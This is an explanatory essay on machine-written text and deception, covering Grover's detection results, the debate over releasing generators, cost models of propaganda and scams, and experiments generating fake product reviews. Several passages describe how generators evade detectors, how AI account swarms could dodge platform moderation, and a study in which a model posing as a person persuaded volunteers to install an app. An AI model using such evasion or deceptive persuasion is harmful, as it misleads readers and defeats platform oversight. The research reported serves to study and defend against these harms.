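To make a detector, Zellers and colleagues added a marker at the end of each article and fine-tuned Grover, with one small extra layer, to classify the article as "human" or "machine" from the network's internal state at that marker. They did the same with the two smaller GPT-2 models. They also tried BERT and FastText. BERT is a Google network that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, which makes it good at classifying text but poor at writing it. FastText is a much simpler program based on short runs of words. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on 8,000 more, one at a time. For each pairing of generator and detector, they reported the result at the nucleus setting where the detector was least accurate. The table shows the percentage of articles classified correctly; random guessing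 would get 50%.

| Detector | Parameters | Articles by Grover-Mega | Articles by Grover-Large | Articles by Grover-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 92.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 80.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 73.1 | 75.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 78.0 | 90.3 |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 70.1 | 80.0 | 89.2 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2 | 76.6 | 84.1 |
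| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2 | 71.9 | 83.5 |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8 | 65.6 | 69.7 |

The paper's abstract compares Grover's 92% accuracy with 73% for the best of the other detectors. This overstates Grover's advantage, because the 92% comes from a version more than four times the size of BERT-Large. Among detectors of about BERT-Large's size, Grover leads by 81% to 73%, and among the smallest it leads by 70% to 67%. More than half of the 19-point gap therefore comes from size. The obvious model of equal size to compare it with was the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was withholding.

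The generator's size also affects detection. A Grover detector was right about 90% of the time against a generator of its own size, over 98% against a smaller one, and at most 81% against a larger one. Grover-Base scored 70% against Grover-Mega, which is better than guessing, but a platform could not moderate news with a detector that is wrong about three articles in ten. In arguing for release, Zellers and colleagues nonetheless wrote that Grover remains an effective detector even when the generator is much larger.

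The 92% also comes from unusually favourable conditions. The detector started from a copy of Grover-Mega saved after 700,000 steps of training, and the generator was the same network after 800,000 steps. The group said this minimised the overlap between the two, but a NeurIPS reviewer could not see how. A platform facing an unknown propagandist would have no model so close to the generator. Still, the method did not depend entirely on this closeness, since a Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles flagged 96% of news articles written by the full GPT-2.

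Grover did much worse when the generator had been altered. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings, and that Grover missed most of the resulting text. But Grover rarely flagged human text by mistake. The Middlebury researchers pointed out that if it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a network of accounts, that would be reasonable grounds for suspicion. This use is more modest than judging single articles, and perhaps more realistic.

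Zellers and colleagues also tested a verifier that had seen few articles from its adversary, Grover-Mega. When it trained on only a small number of Grover-Mega's articles, accuracy stayed around 50%. When the researchers added articles from Grover-Large to bring the training set to 5,000 examples, between 16 and 256 examples from Grover-Mega were enough for about 78%. Accuracy rose towards 92% as the share from Grover-Mega grew, and to 98% when they increased the total number of examples. This result supports publication better than any of their others, because articles from a weaker model in the same family, which anyone could download, raised accuracy from chance to a level high enough to flag suspect articles.

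The detector's 92% accuracy was measured on a test set in which half the articles were machine-written. Its flags would be less reliable where fakes are rare. If only ten articles in a thousand were machine-written, a detector that was 92% accurate on both real and fake articles would catch about nine of the fakes but also flag about 79 real articles, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. For this reason, the group wanted people to check the detector's verdicts.

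### Why a generator can detect its own text

Zellers and colleagues begin their explanation with a dilemma for the adversary. If Grover samples without restriction, an occasional odd token spoils the text that follows, as it did with GPT-2, a weakness researchers call exposure bias. When measured with Grover-Mega, such text had higher perplexity than human text, and the gap widened as the article went on.

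Nucleus sampling limits the drift, but it leaves a trace of its own. With p = 0.96, the program never draws from the least likely 4% of the distribution, while people do so all the time. If each token a person writes falls within the top 96% with probability 0.96, the chance that all n tokens of a text do so is 0.96ⁿ:

- for 100 tokens, 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%
- for 500 tokens, 0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000014, or about 1.4 in a billion

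A 500-token text by a person would contain about 20 tokens from the excluded tail, while one by the machine would contain none. This estimate is rough because it treats tokens as independent and ignores that the nucleus usually covers somewhat more than 96%, since it includes the whole of the token that takes it past the threshold. But even using 98%, the chance that a person's 500-token text contains no tail tokens is only about 1 in 24,000.

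To exploit this, a detector needs to identify the tokens the generator excluded, which depend on the generator's own probabilities. A closely related model computes nearly the same list, but a different model's list includes some tokens the generator allowed, so machine-written text becomes harder to distinguish from human text. Zellers and colleagues suggested that this was why BERT did worse than Grover, even though BERT can read in both directions. They found that detection was hardest at values of p between roughly 0.92 and 0.98, where the text neither drifts far nor shows an obvious cut. BERT-Large had most trouble at a lower p than Grover-Large did, which suggests that excluding more tokens gave BERT-Large little extra help.

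None of this proves that the detector worked by noticing missing words, and one reviewer complained that the paper didn't show how it reached its verdicts. Later tests by OpenAI give the explanation some support. A detector trained on top-k samples from the full GPT-2 was right 99% of the time on other top-k samples, but only 50% of the time on unrestricted samples from the same model, so it had evidently learned to recognize one sampling method rather than machine writing in general.

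An adversary can try to evade detection by changing the sampling method. Zellers and colleagues listed other options, such as using models that don't write from left to right or that train on their own output. They tried generating many articles and keeping those that were hardest for a detector to identify, but this didn't work well on long texts.

### The argument for release

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" gives two reasons for publishing Grover. Serious adversaries can build their own version, so withholding the model wouldn't stop them. Grover is also the best detector of the text it generates, so withholding it would deprive everyone else of that defense. According to the paper, if generators stay private, "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks".

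In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, also argued that Grover was not yet very dangerous. Its articles were long enough to be recognizable as machine-written, and keeping them tightly on message, as propaganda requires, would take a lot of human work. Anyone serious about misuse had far more than $35,000 to spend and would train a larger model. Zellers rejected the compromise of letting researchers query a model without giving them a copy, because it would either fail to stop misuse or be too restrictive for research on defences.

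If Grover is cheap for a propagandist to build, though, it is also cheap for a defender, so withholding it would hinder the defence as little as the attack. An earlier version of the argument handles this problem better. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, made it the day after OpenAI's announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, because nobody seemed to have made a serious case for the other side.

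Howard first estimated what a copy of GPT-2 would cost. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so training a copy in a month would take 80. Renting ten eight-processor servers at $7.34 an hour each would cost around $50,000 for the month, and trial and error might double that to $100,000. Someone with more patience could buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and wait ten months. The $50,000 estimate matched what the Brown University students' replica would have cost that summer.

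A $100,000 barrier keeps out small organisations but not governments, and Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign power stepping up its disinformation campaigns. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify such campaigns and push back against them. This would work best with many people taking part, as in Wikipedia or open-source software. People who could not try the model would also find it hard to form a sound opinion of it. In Howard's version of the argument, withholding a model therefore hurts defenders more than attackers, because there are many defenders and they have little money.

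Howard did not endorse the conclusion, and wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should publish the model. Withholding it would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. Publishing it without warning would resemble a "zero-day" in computer security, an attack on a flaw that nobody has had time to fix, and Howard was wary of making that normal in AI. Release would bring malicious use sooner, but secrecy would leave fewer defences and less understanding.

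In OpenAI's November 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues agreed that publishing models had benefits, but replied that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". The attacker has the easier task, because a propagandist can use a downloaded generator the same day, whereas a detector helps only after a platform has installed it, chosen a cut-off and found people to deal with the false alarms. Publication also helped others build generators, including the Brown students, who started from Grover's code.

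### Detectors that cannot write

OpenAI's second answer challenged the factual premise. It built a detector from RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT that, like BERT, fills in blanks and is not designed to write. RoBERTa differs from GPT-2 in its architecture and in how it divides text into tokens. After fine-tuning, it detected samples from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. This can't be compared directly with Grover's 92%, since OpenAI used general web text and different training conditions. But in OpenAI's own tests, RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 detector of equal capacity at spotting GPT-2's text. Solaiman and colleagues called this "in part contrary" to the Grover result. They thought that a network that doesn't have to write could have a design better suited to detection, such as one that reads in both directions.

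The finding removes a problem that Grover's developers had thought unavoidable. Their project page, *Grover* (2019), warned that strong detectors of disinformation would also be strong generators of it, so nobody could publish a detector without also publishing a generator. A RoBERTa detector gives a propagandist very little help with writing. But as OpenAI acknowledged when it released its own, an adversary can use the detector to evade detection by testing drafts on it until one passes.

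Defenders still need samples of the generator's text. OpenAI found that a detector trained on the largest GPT-2's text worked well on the smaller models' text, while one trained on a small model's text did worse on the large model's. *M4* (2023), a benchmark with several generators, also found that every detector did best on the generator it had trained on, and RoBERTa was again the best of the five tested. A developer can publish samples and keep the model, as OpenAI did in May 2019, but a fixed set of samples covers only the settings its maker thought of. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. Researchers who have the model can produce such variants and train detectors on them.

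The project page's broader idea, that a generator is "most familiar with its own habits, quirks, and traits", has not held up well since. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tested 23 models as detectors of text written by 15 models. Without fine-tuning the detectors, they altered a few words of each text and measured how far its probability fell under the detecting model, since machine-written text tends to lose more from such changes. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a machine-written text above a human one, where 0.5 is guessing. Being the generator, or from the same model family, helped a little. On text by the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, that model scored 0.91, smaller OPT models scored 0.87 to 0.89, and a small GPT-2 scored 0.84. But the best all-round detector among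 the fully trained models was one of the smallest, the 125-million-parameter OPT, which scored 0.81 on text by ChatGPT, compared with 0.58 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Larger models were usually worse detectors under this method, whereas larger Grover models were better ones.

Researchers can ask today's chatbots whether they wrote a given text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten such models and found that most fell short of a 90% baseline at recognising their own text, and that they did little better than chance at picking the author from all ten. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), the model Mistral-7B could not reliably detect its own output either. The largest comparison, *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), had 15 models judge 15,000 texts by one another and 1,000 by people. The models had no consistent advantage on their own text, with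 some doing slightly better on it and some slightly worse. Accuracy depended on the detector's ability, and the average rose from 52% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 94% for those of 2026.

These models were prompted with a question and had no special training, whereas Grover was trained on thousands of labelled examples, so the later results don't overturn its 92% accuracy. But they undercut the general rule that Zellers and colleagues drew from it. A strong generator may well be a good detector, but defenders can often do as well with some other model, which weakens the case for publishing any particular generator.

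### What the group published, and when

Grover's developers argued for publishing models but were cautious with their own, releasing it in stages. Around the end of May 2019 they opened a web demonstration in which anyone could generate an article. In June they published the code and the two smaller models. Research teams could apply for the largest, Grover-Mega, and more than 30 received it after the group checked who they were. On 17 September the group dropped the application form and let anyone download Grover-Mega, reasoning that other large models were public by then and that few people outside research would have a use for it. They kept a form for the RealNews data. The release took under four months, compared with nine for OpenAI's staged release, and outside researchers could study the largest model almost from the start.

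Zellers admitted in The Gradient that vetting every applicant took a lot of time and that the group had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another laboratory with a larger generator might choose different rules. Zellers suggested that researchers submit a smaller model along with their paper, and that reviewers vote on whether to publish the full one. The reviewers would have had to judge the danger of the full model from the smaller one, and text from the small version of Grover was much easier to detect.

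## The case for doubt: whether writing was what limited deception

OpenAI and Grover's developers disagreed about publishing strong models, but both expected machine-written text to be of real use to deceivers. Others doubted this. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) quotes an account of a 2020 workshop where some participants thought people might still produce disinformation more cheaply than machines, while others thought automation would cost much less.

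The doubters make three main arguments. Deceivers may find it harder to deliver their messages and win trust than to write the messages. False news may be limited by a lack of readers rather than a lack of writers. Machine-written text can also be true.

### When cheaper text matters

A simple cost model helps with the first argument. Let N be the number of messages in a campaign, s the share that succeed and V the value of each success. Let w be the cost of writing a message and d the cost of delivering it, including the cost of replacing accounts that a platform closes. Then

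profit = N × (s × V − w − d)

Suppose that two swindlers each send 10,000 messages. One message in a hundred succeeds and brings in $100, so the average message earns $1.00. Both swindlers spend $1.20 per message, but one spends most of it on writing and the other on delivery. A language model then cuts the cost of writing by 90%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Writing dominates | Delivery dominates |
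|---|---|---|
| Income per message | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Delivery cost per message | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Writing cost per message, by hand | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Total profit, by hand | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Writing cost per message, with a model | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| Total profit, with a model | $7,000 | −$200 |

The model turns the first campaign into a good business. The second still loses money, and would break even only if the text were free. Its owner would gain more from better messages than from cheaper ones. Raising the success rate from 1% to 1.5% would bring in another 50 cents per message, two and a half times the cost of writing one by hand.

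Some deceivers write so little that automating the writing would save them almost no work. A bulk phisher writes one message and sends it a million times, and the people who ran the false news sites in Veles copied their articles from others.

Romance-baiting is closer to the first case. Scammers court or befriend a victim by text for weeks, then press the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficked and forced to do the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and chatted with them. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies.

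Yet Gressel and colleagues heard of no gang that had handed the whole conversation to a model. Writing was most of the work, but insiders said the main obstacle to automating it was cost, since the forced labour of trafficked workers was still cheaper than a model's API fees. The gangs also left the final stage, when the victim pays, to their most skilled staff.

### What a propagandist would save

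Musser made a much more careful estimate for propaganda on social media, using job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. The estimate put wages at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost came to 44 cents per post, close to what the Internet Research Agency had paid Marat Burkhard for a comment. Running a language model would cost at most 2.4 cents per post, but in most campaigns someone would still have to check the drafts.

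Whether the model saves money therefore depends on how many drafts are usable and how much faster a person can review a draft than write a post. If a worker can review four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the model saves money when more than one draft in four is usable (ignoring the small cost of running it). Musser had no direct measurement of the speed-up, and so drew values at random from a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers. On average, the model broke even when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%.

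If three in four of a language model's drafts were usable, propagandists would cut their writing costs by about two thirds, saving around $3 million over 10 million tweets, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few operations were that large. In Twitter's incomplete disclosures for 2018 to 2021, Musser found only three countries whose state-linked accounts had posted more than 10 million tweets: Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Russia's had posted about 5 million. At the same rate, Russia would have saved about $1.5 million over three years, a useful amount but hardly decisive for a state.

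Musser's figures cover only writing, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. Newer prices seem at first to contradict this. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what sellers charge for the text-message verification that a new account needs. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives the index's average prices as 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 12 cents for Amazon. Verifying an account thus costs less than writing a single post by hand, and one account can publish many posts.

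But verification only opens the account. The owner still has to keep the platform from closing it and attract readers, and the index doesn't measure the cost of either. Trust is even harder to gain. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. A language model can improve the text of a post but can do little to improve the poster's reputation.

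Propagandists also don't always adopt a tool that would save them money. Musser recalls that analysts in the 2010s expected Russia to release a wave of faked videos, but these remained a minor part of its operations for years after the technology existed. Some propaganda offices may even have reason to avoid saving labour, if their standing depends on how many people they employ.

### Whether readers want more false news

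Language models increase the supply of false stories by making them easier to write. A larger supply increases their spread only if false stories were scarce or readers wanted more than they could find. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that neither was true. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them. Most were read by a small group of very active users, who differed from others in their strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not in their access to false stories. Conspiracy theories are similarly easy to find all over the world, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

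In the cost model, this means the success rate falls as the number of messages rises. People have limited attention, and the few who want false stories already have plenty to choose from.

Simon, Altay and Mercier apply similar reasoning to quality. Propagandists could already have made their work look more professional, for instance with photo-editing software, but often didn't bother. Language models can also help honest journalists. Because people see so much more reliable news than false news, they calculate that AI would have to raise the appeal of false news 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news to help false news more overall.

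In 2025, Simon and Altay looked back on the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI had mattered much less than older influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of persuading anyone during a campaign. In one experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They accept that a conversation with a language model can change people's opinions considerably. But researchers paid people to take part in the studies that showed this, and a campaign would have to find some other way to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

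The argument from demand is strong for news in wealthy democracies, where most of the evidence comes from, though Simon, Altay and Mercier say they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for fraud. Nobody goes looking for a phishing email, and someone who reads a fake restaurant review wanted a real one. In these cases the deceiver exploits a demand for honest messages. *Misinformation reloaded?* lists scams among the problems that alarm about misinformation could overshadow.

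### Machine-written and false are different things

The third argument is that detecting machine-written text is not the same as detecting false text. The senior reviewer who summed up the NeurIPS reviews of Grover warned that Zellers and colleagues risked confusing "fake text", which a computer has written, with "fake news", which is untrue whoever wrote it. A computer-written summary of a basketball game, for example, may be accurate in every detail. Another reviewer was disappointed that the paper did not try to separate truthful articles from untruthful ones, since the danger of these models lay in untruth.

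In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether stylometry, the analysis of writing style, could separate a language model's true statements from its false ones. They imagined two people using the same model, an honest one who keeps only the true statements and a dishonest one who keeps only the false ones. Their detector was Grover-Mega, which they fine-tuned for each task.

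In the first experiment, the researchers had Grover answer questions about CNN articles, writing each answer at the end of the article. They threw out the 29% of answers that made no sense, labelled the rest true or false by hand, and deleted the sentence in the article that held the real answer. In the second experiment, they reversed statements in *New York Times* articles. A program deleted some instances of "not" or "no" at random and added the same number elsewhere, using GPT-2 to find places where a negation would sound natural.

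They then gave the detector the easier job of telling human from machine writing:

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grover's true answers and its false ones | 71% |
| Original articles and copies with 2 negations changed | 53% |
| Original articles and copies with 6 negations changed | 65% |
| Original articles and copies with 10 negations changed | 65% |
| Human answers and Grover's answers | 83% |
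| Human articles and ones with a single sentence added by GPT-2 | 95% |
| Human texts and texts written entirely by GPT-2 | 94% |

The detector could spot one machine-written sentence in a long human article, but it did little better than guessing when the meaning of two statements in an article had been changed. Even its 71% accuracy on answers overstates how well it detected false ones. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a simple program that looked only at length reached 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

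Schuster and colleagues also gave about 100 of the answers to two volunteers and scored the volunteers by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The volunteer who had only the text scored 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71, while the one who could look things up scored 0.84. This suggests that checking facts helps more than studying style, but the evidence is weak because there was only one person in each role.

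The likely reason is that people write differently when they lie, which is how Ott and colleagues' program caught fake hotel reviews. A language model writes true and false sentences in the same style. This result only partly supports the sceptics. It undermines the idea that all machine-written text is suspect, but Schuster and colleagues also warn that machine-written falsehoods may be harder to detect than human ones. As honest writers use language models more, detecting machine-written text will become less useful for finding dishonest writers.

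The distinction applies to reviews and email too. A customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an account of a real meal has still written an honest review, while a paid reviewer who never visited the restaurant has written a fake one whether or not they used a chatbot.

### Replies from the worried side

People who still expect serious harm answer that language models do more than make writing cheaper. In the cost model, they could also raise the success rate, let a deceiver reach more people and lower the cost of delivery.

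Messages tailored to their readers would succeed more often. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that could maintain lasting identities, adapt messages to each community's beliefs and test many versions to see which work. These accounts could also make an opinion look popular, which does not depend on readers wanting false stories. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content there, and the content had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. It could equally be evidence that persuasion is hard whoever does the writing.

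*Misinformation reloaded?* objects that a language model has no information about its targets and that tailored political messages have small effects at best. The objection is less convincing for scams, where the victims supply the details themselves. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a person and a language model posing as one. On the last day, 46% installed a harmless app at the model's request, compared with 18% for the human partner. The sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours' training. Still, the model did well at the kind of work that most of a scam compound's staff do.

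Translation by language models lets deceivers reach victims whose languages they don't know. The scam workers used ChatGPT to write in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. It also helps propagandists avoid the stilted phrases and mistranslated idioms that, Musser notes, have often given foreign operations away. The advantage is smaller in languages for which models have little training data. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find that models write less convincingly in many African languages, but that moderation and detection programs also work less well in them.

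Language models could make delivery cheaper by varying the wording of posts. Propagandists often save time by posting the same text from many accounts, and platforms look for such copies to find the accounts. A language model can word every post differently at almost no extra cost, so accounts might last longer. That would save money even in a campaign where delivery is the main expense. Platforms can still look at who follows whom and when accounts post, though Schroeder and colleagues expect AI-controlled accounts to vary their timing as well.

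Most of this remains a forecast. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no catastrophe in the 2024 elections but warn against mistaking that for stability. The R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* likewise found the effects far smaller than people had feared, but warned that better tools might bring the harm in 2026. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* acknowledged that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It also acknowledged that experiments showing how cheaply a small model can write propaganda do not establish what a whole campaign would cost.

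The cases for withholding, for publishing and for doubt therefore part on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Does machine-written text work on people, and does it work better than what deceivers wrote by hand? Without an effect on readers, there was little reason to withhold GPT-2.
- Has the volume of deceptive text grown? The sceptics expect delivery and demand to hold it back, or to leave the extra text unread.
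- Can people or programs recognise machine-written text? Grover's developers argued for publication largely because they thought a published generator would make this possible.
- Can anyone show where a text came from? As honest writers take up the same models, it becomes more useful to know who produced a text, and with which model, than to know merely that a machine was involved.

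## Fake product reviews: the experiments and what happened on review sites

Between 2017 and 2019, three research teams built programs that wrote product reviews and tested whether readers and detectors could identify them as fake. Readers did badly in all three sets of tests and have done no better since. On review sites, researchers have found some machine-written text but no large increase in fake reviews.

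### A network trained on Yelp

Yao and colleagues trained their character-level network on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews, which took about three days on one graphics card. The network had no information about the target restaurant, so a second program replaced the food-related nouns in each generated review with food words from real reviews of that restaurant. This could turn a review suited to a Japanese restaurant into one for an Italian restaurant.

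The researchers first tested the reviews on a filter like those built to catch paid human reviewers. It used 77 features of the language, such as sentence length and the share of positive words. As examples of human fakes, they used the reviews that Yelp's own system had filtered out, about 12% of a collection of 2.1 million. They then replaced those fakes with machine-written reviews. On the hardest batch, the filter had a precision of 18.48% and a recall of 58.37%.

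Next they showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sets of 20 reviews of one restaurant, with up to five machine-written ones among them, and asked them to mark the fakes. On the batch that fooled them best, the workers had a precision of 40.6% and a recall of 16.2%. These percentages correspond to roughly the following counts in every thousand reviews:

| | Machine-written reviews caught | Real reviews wrongly flagged |
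|---|---|---|
| Filter | 70 of 120 | 309 of 880 |
| Human judges | 20 of 125 | 30 of 875 |

The filter flagged a third of the real reviews, and its flags were right only slightly more often than random ones. The workers flagged far fewer reviews, and four in ten of their flags were right, compared with one in eight for random flagging. But they missed five in six of the machine-written reviews.

Workers noticed repetition more than mistakes. At a temperature of 0.1, the network repeated itself, for example by describing the food as "always great" twice in four sentences, and workers identified more of these reviews as fake. At 1.0 it wrote lines like "It was so delicious that I didn't spell it!!", which apparently passed as human. In a second survey, workers rated the usefulness of the reviews they had taken for real. The machine-written ones averaged 3.15 out of 5 and the real ones 3.28.

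Yao and colleagues also proposed a defence. Even when the network's sentences looked right, the characters did not follow one another with quite the same frequencies as in human writing. To exploit this, a review site would train two networks of its own, one on machine-written reviews and one on real ones, and run each new review through both:

score = average of log [ P_machine(next character) / P_human(next character) ]

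A score above zero means the review fits the first network better, and the site flags it. When trained on 120,000 machine-written reviews, this method had a precision above 98% and a recall above 97%, but its F1 score fell to 0.80 when it was trained on only 1,000.

Yao and colleagues expected the defence to last because a network of fixed size cannot store everything about its training text, so some of the detail of human writing is always lost. An attacker could reduce the loss with a larger network, but doubling the network from 1,024 to 2,048 units made detection only 2.7% worse and increased training time by 435%. A site could also offset part of the attacker's gain by requiring at least 300 characters per review, since the defence works better on longer texts. The researchers concluded that a large enough network would be too expensive for all but the richest attackers.

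This reasoning assumed that attackers would train their own networks. Sixteen months after the paper came out, OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2, so attackers could then start from a network that someone else had paid to train.

### Staying on the subject

Swapping nouns produced some odd results. In *Stay On-Topic*, Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018) applied the technique to a review of a Japanese restaurant, and it changed "garlic knots for breakfast" to "garlic knots for sushi". They instead treated review writing as translation, training a translation network to turn a line of facts into a review. Each of the 2.9 million training pairs matched a real review with the star rating and the restaurant's name, city, state and type of food. Training took one night on a home computer and used about $1.30 of electricity.

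At first, 43% of the generated sentences began with "Great food". To get more variety, the team made a random 30% of the vocabulary less likely in each review, penalised words the network had already used, and added typing errors and common misspellings. Mechanical Turk workers then flagged 40% of the reviews from the most convincing version as fake, but also 37% of the real ones, so they did little better than guessing.

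A second test used 20 people with computer science training, who practised beforehand and knew that each set of 30 reviews contained four fakes. They found 61% of the fakes made with Yao and colleagues' method but only 20% of those made with the new method. Guessing would have found 13%. The comparison is weakened because Juuti and colleagues had to rebuild the older network, which its makers could not share, and because 19 of the 20 participants were not native English speakers.

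The researchers' own detector, trained on the new fake reviews, reached an F1 score of 97%. Detectors trained on older fake reviews, whether written by people or by the earlier network, missed the new ones.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, wanted to know how little skill an attacker needed. They downloaded the smallest GPT-2 model and fine-tuned it on Amazon and Yelp reviews. OpenAI had not released its training code, so they used a version someone else had put on GitHub. They then prompted the model with a real review to generate similar text. About a third of the results had the wrong sentiment, such as praise where the attacker wanted a complaint, so they filtered these out with a BERT classifier that was 96% accurate.

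Eighty volunteers then tried to pick the one real review out of four. They succeeded between 20.8% and 34.6% of the time, depending on the generator and the source of the reviews, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the fine-tuned GPT-2, they succeeded 26% of the time on Amazon reviews and 28% on Yelp reviews. Volunteers rated its Amazon reviews as more fluent than the real ones, but its Yelp reviews as less fluent.

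Detectors did better than people but still made many errors. Grover, which was trained on news articles, had an equal error rate of 40.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector had one of 23.5%. The best combination of detectors reached 22.5%. A site using that combination at the equal-error threshold would wrongly flag more than a fifth of its genuine reviews. These rates are approximate because the test included only 160 real reviews.

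### Accounts, purchases and prices

None of the three teams reported posting a review on a live site, so their experiments showed that a program could write fake reviews but not whether the reviews would stay up. Yao and colleagues considered only the text. Juuti and colleagues assumed that an attacker could easily create enough accounts to defeat account checks. Adelani and colleagues described an attacker who simply submits the reviews.

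Writing probably accounted for little of the price of a fake review. Ott and colleagues paid $1 for a convincing hotel review that nobody had to post, while Yao and colleagues found advertisements offering Yelp reviews for an average of $19.60. The comparison is rough because the prices are six years apart and come from different markets. If it holds, a seller of Yelp reviews who stopped paying writers would save about a twentieth of the price. Most of the rest pays for delivery, as defined in the cost model above, or is profit. Juuti and colleagues also thought that better filters had raised the price of good fakes.

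Sellers bought fake reviews because they increased sales. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of 1,500 products whose sellers had asked for fake Amazon reviews in private Facebook groups. Those sellers raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average, which hurt honest competitors. Human reviewers wrote enough text to meet the demand.

### Readers and newer models

With current chatbots, readers have lost even the small advantage they had in 2017. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues tested a representative sample of 300 UK adults on 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. The team had studied real reviews and told the model to imitate their faults, including about five mistakes per ten reviews. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They were too suspicious of positive reviews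 and too trusting of fake negative ones. Several language models did no better at the same task, usually erring by accepting fake reviews as real.

Balázs Kovács, a Yale professor cited in ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, also found that people can't tell AI-written reviews from human-written ones, and that short texts may fool detectors too. Detectors trained to spot AI-written reviews still have the weakness that Juuti and colleagues ran into. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) fine-tuned a detector that scored 99.98% on reviews like those it had trained on but did worse on an outside benchmark.

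Meng and colleagues concluded that a review site is open to automated fraud unless it reliably checks that reviewers bought the product. That shifts the defence from judging the text to checking the account, which the early experiments had left out.

### Counting machine-written reviews

Fake reviews were common before language models could have written many of them. Yelp's filter had removed about one in eight of the reviews in Yao and colleagues' collection. A 2023 UK government study, cited by Meng and colleagues, estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was fake, most of them positive. The study counted a review as fake if it described no real experience and was meant to mislead, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

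The best-known figure for machine-written reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran the detector on 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products. It flagged 909, or 3%. TechRadar reports that the share ranged from 1.7% for garden products to just over 5% in some other categories. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others.

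Spero's post gives no error rate for the detector, and even a low one would matter when the share is this small. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, nearly a third of the 909 would be false alarms. The sample also covers only the most visible reviews of the most popular products, while Amazon says its customers leave nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings a year.

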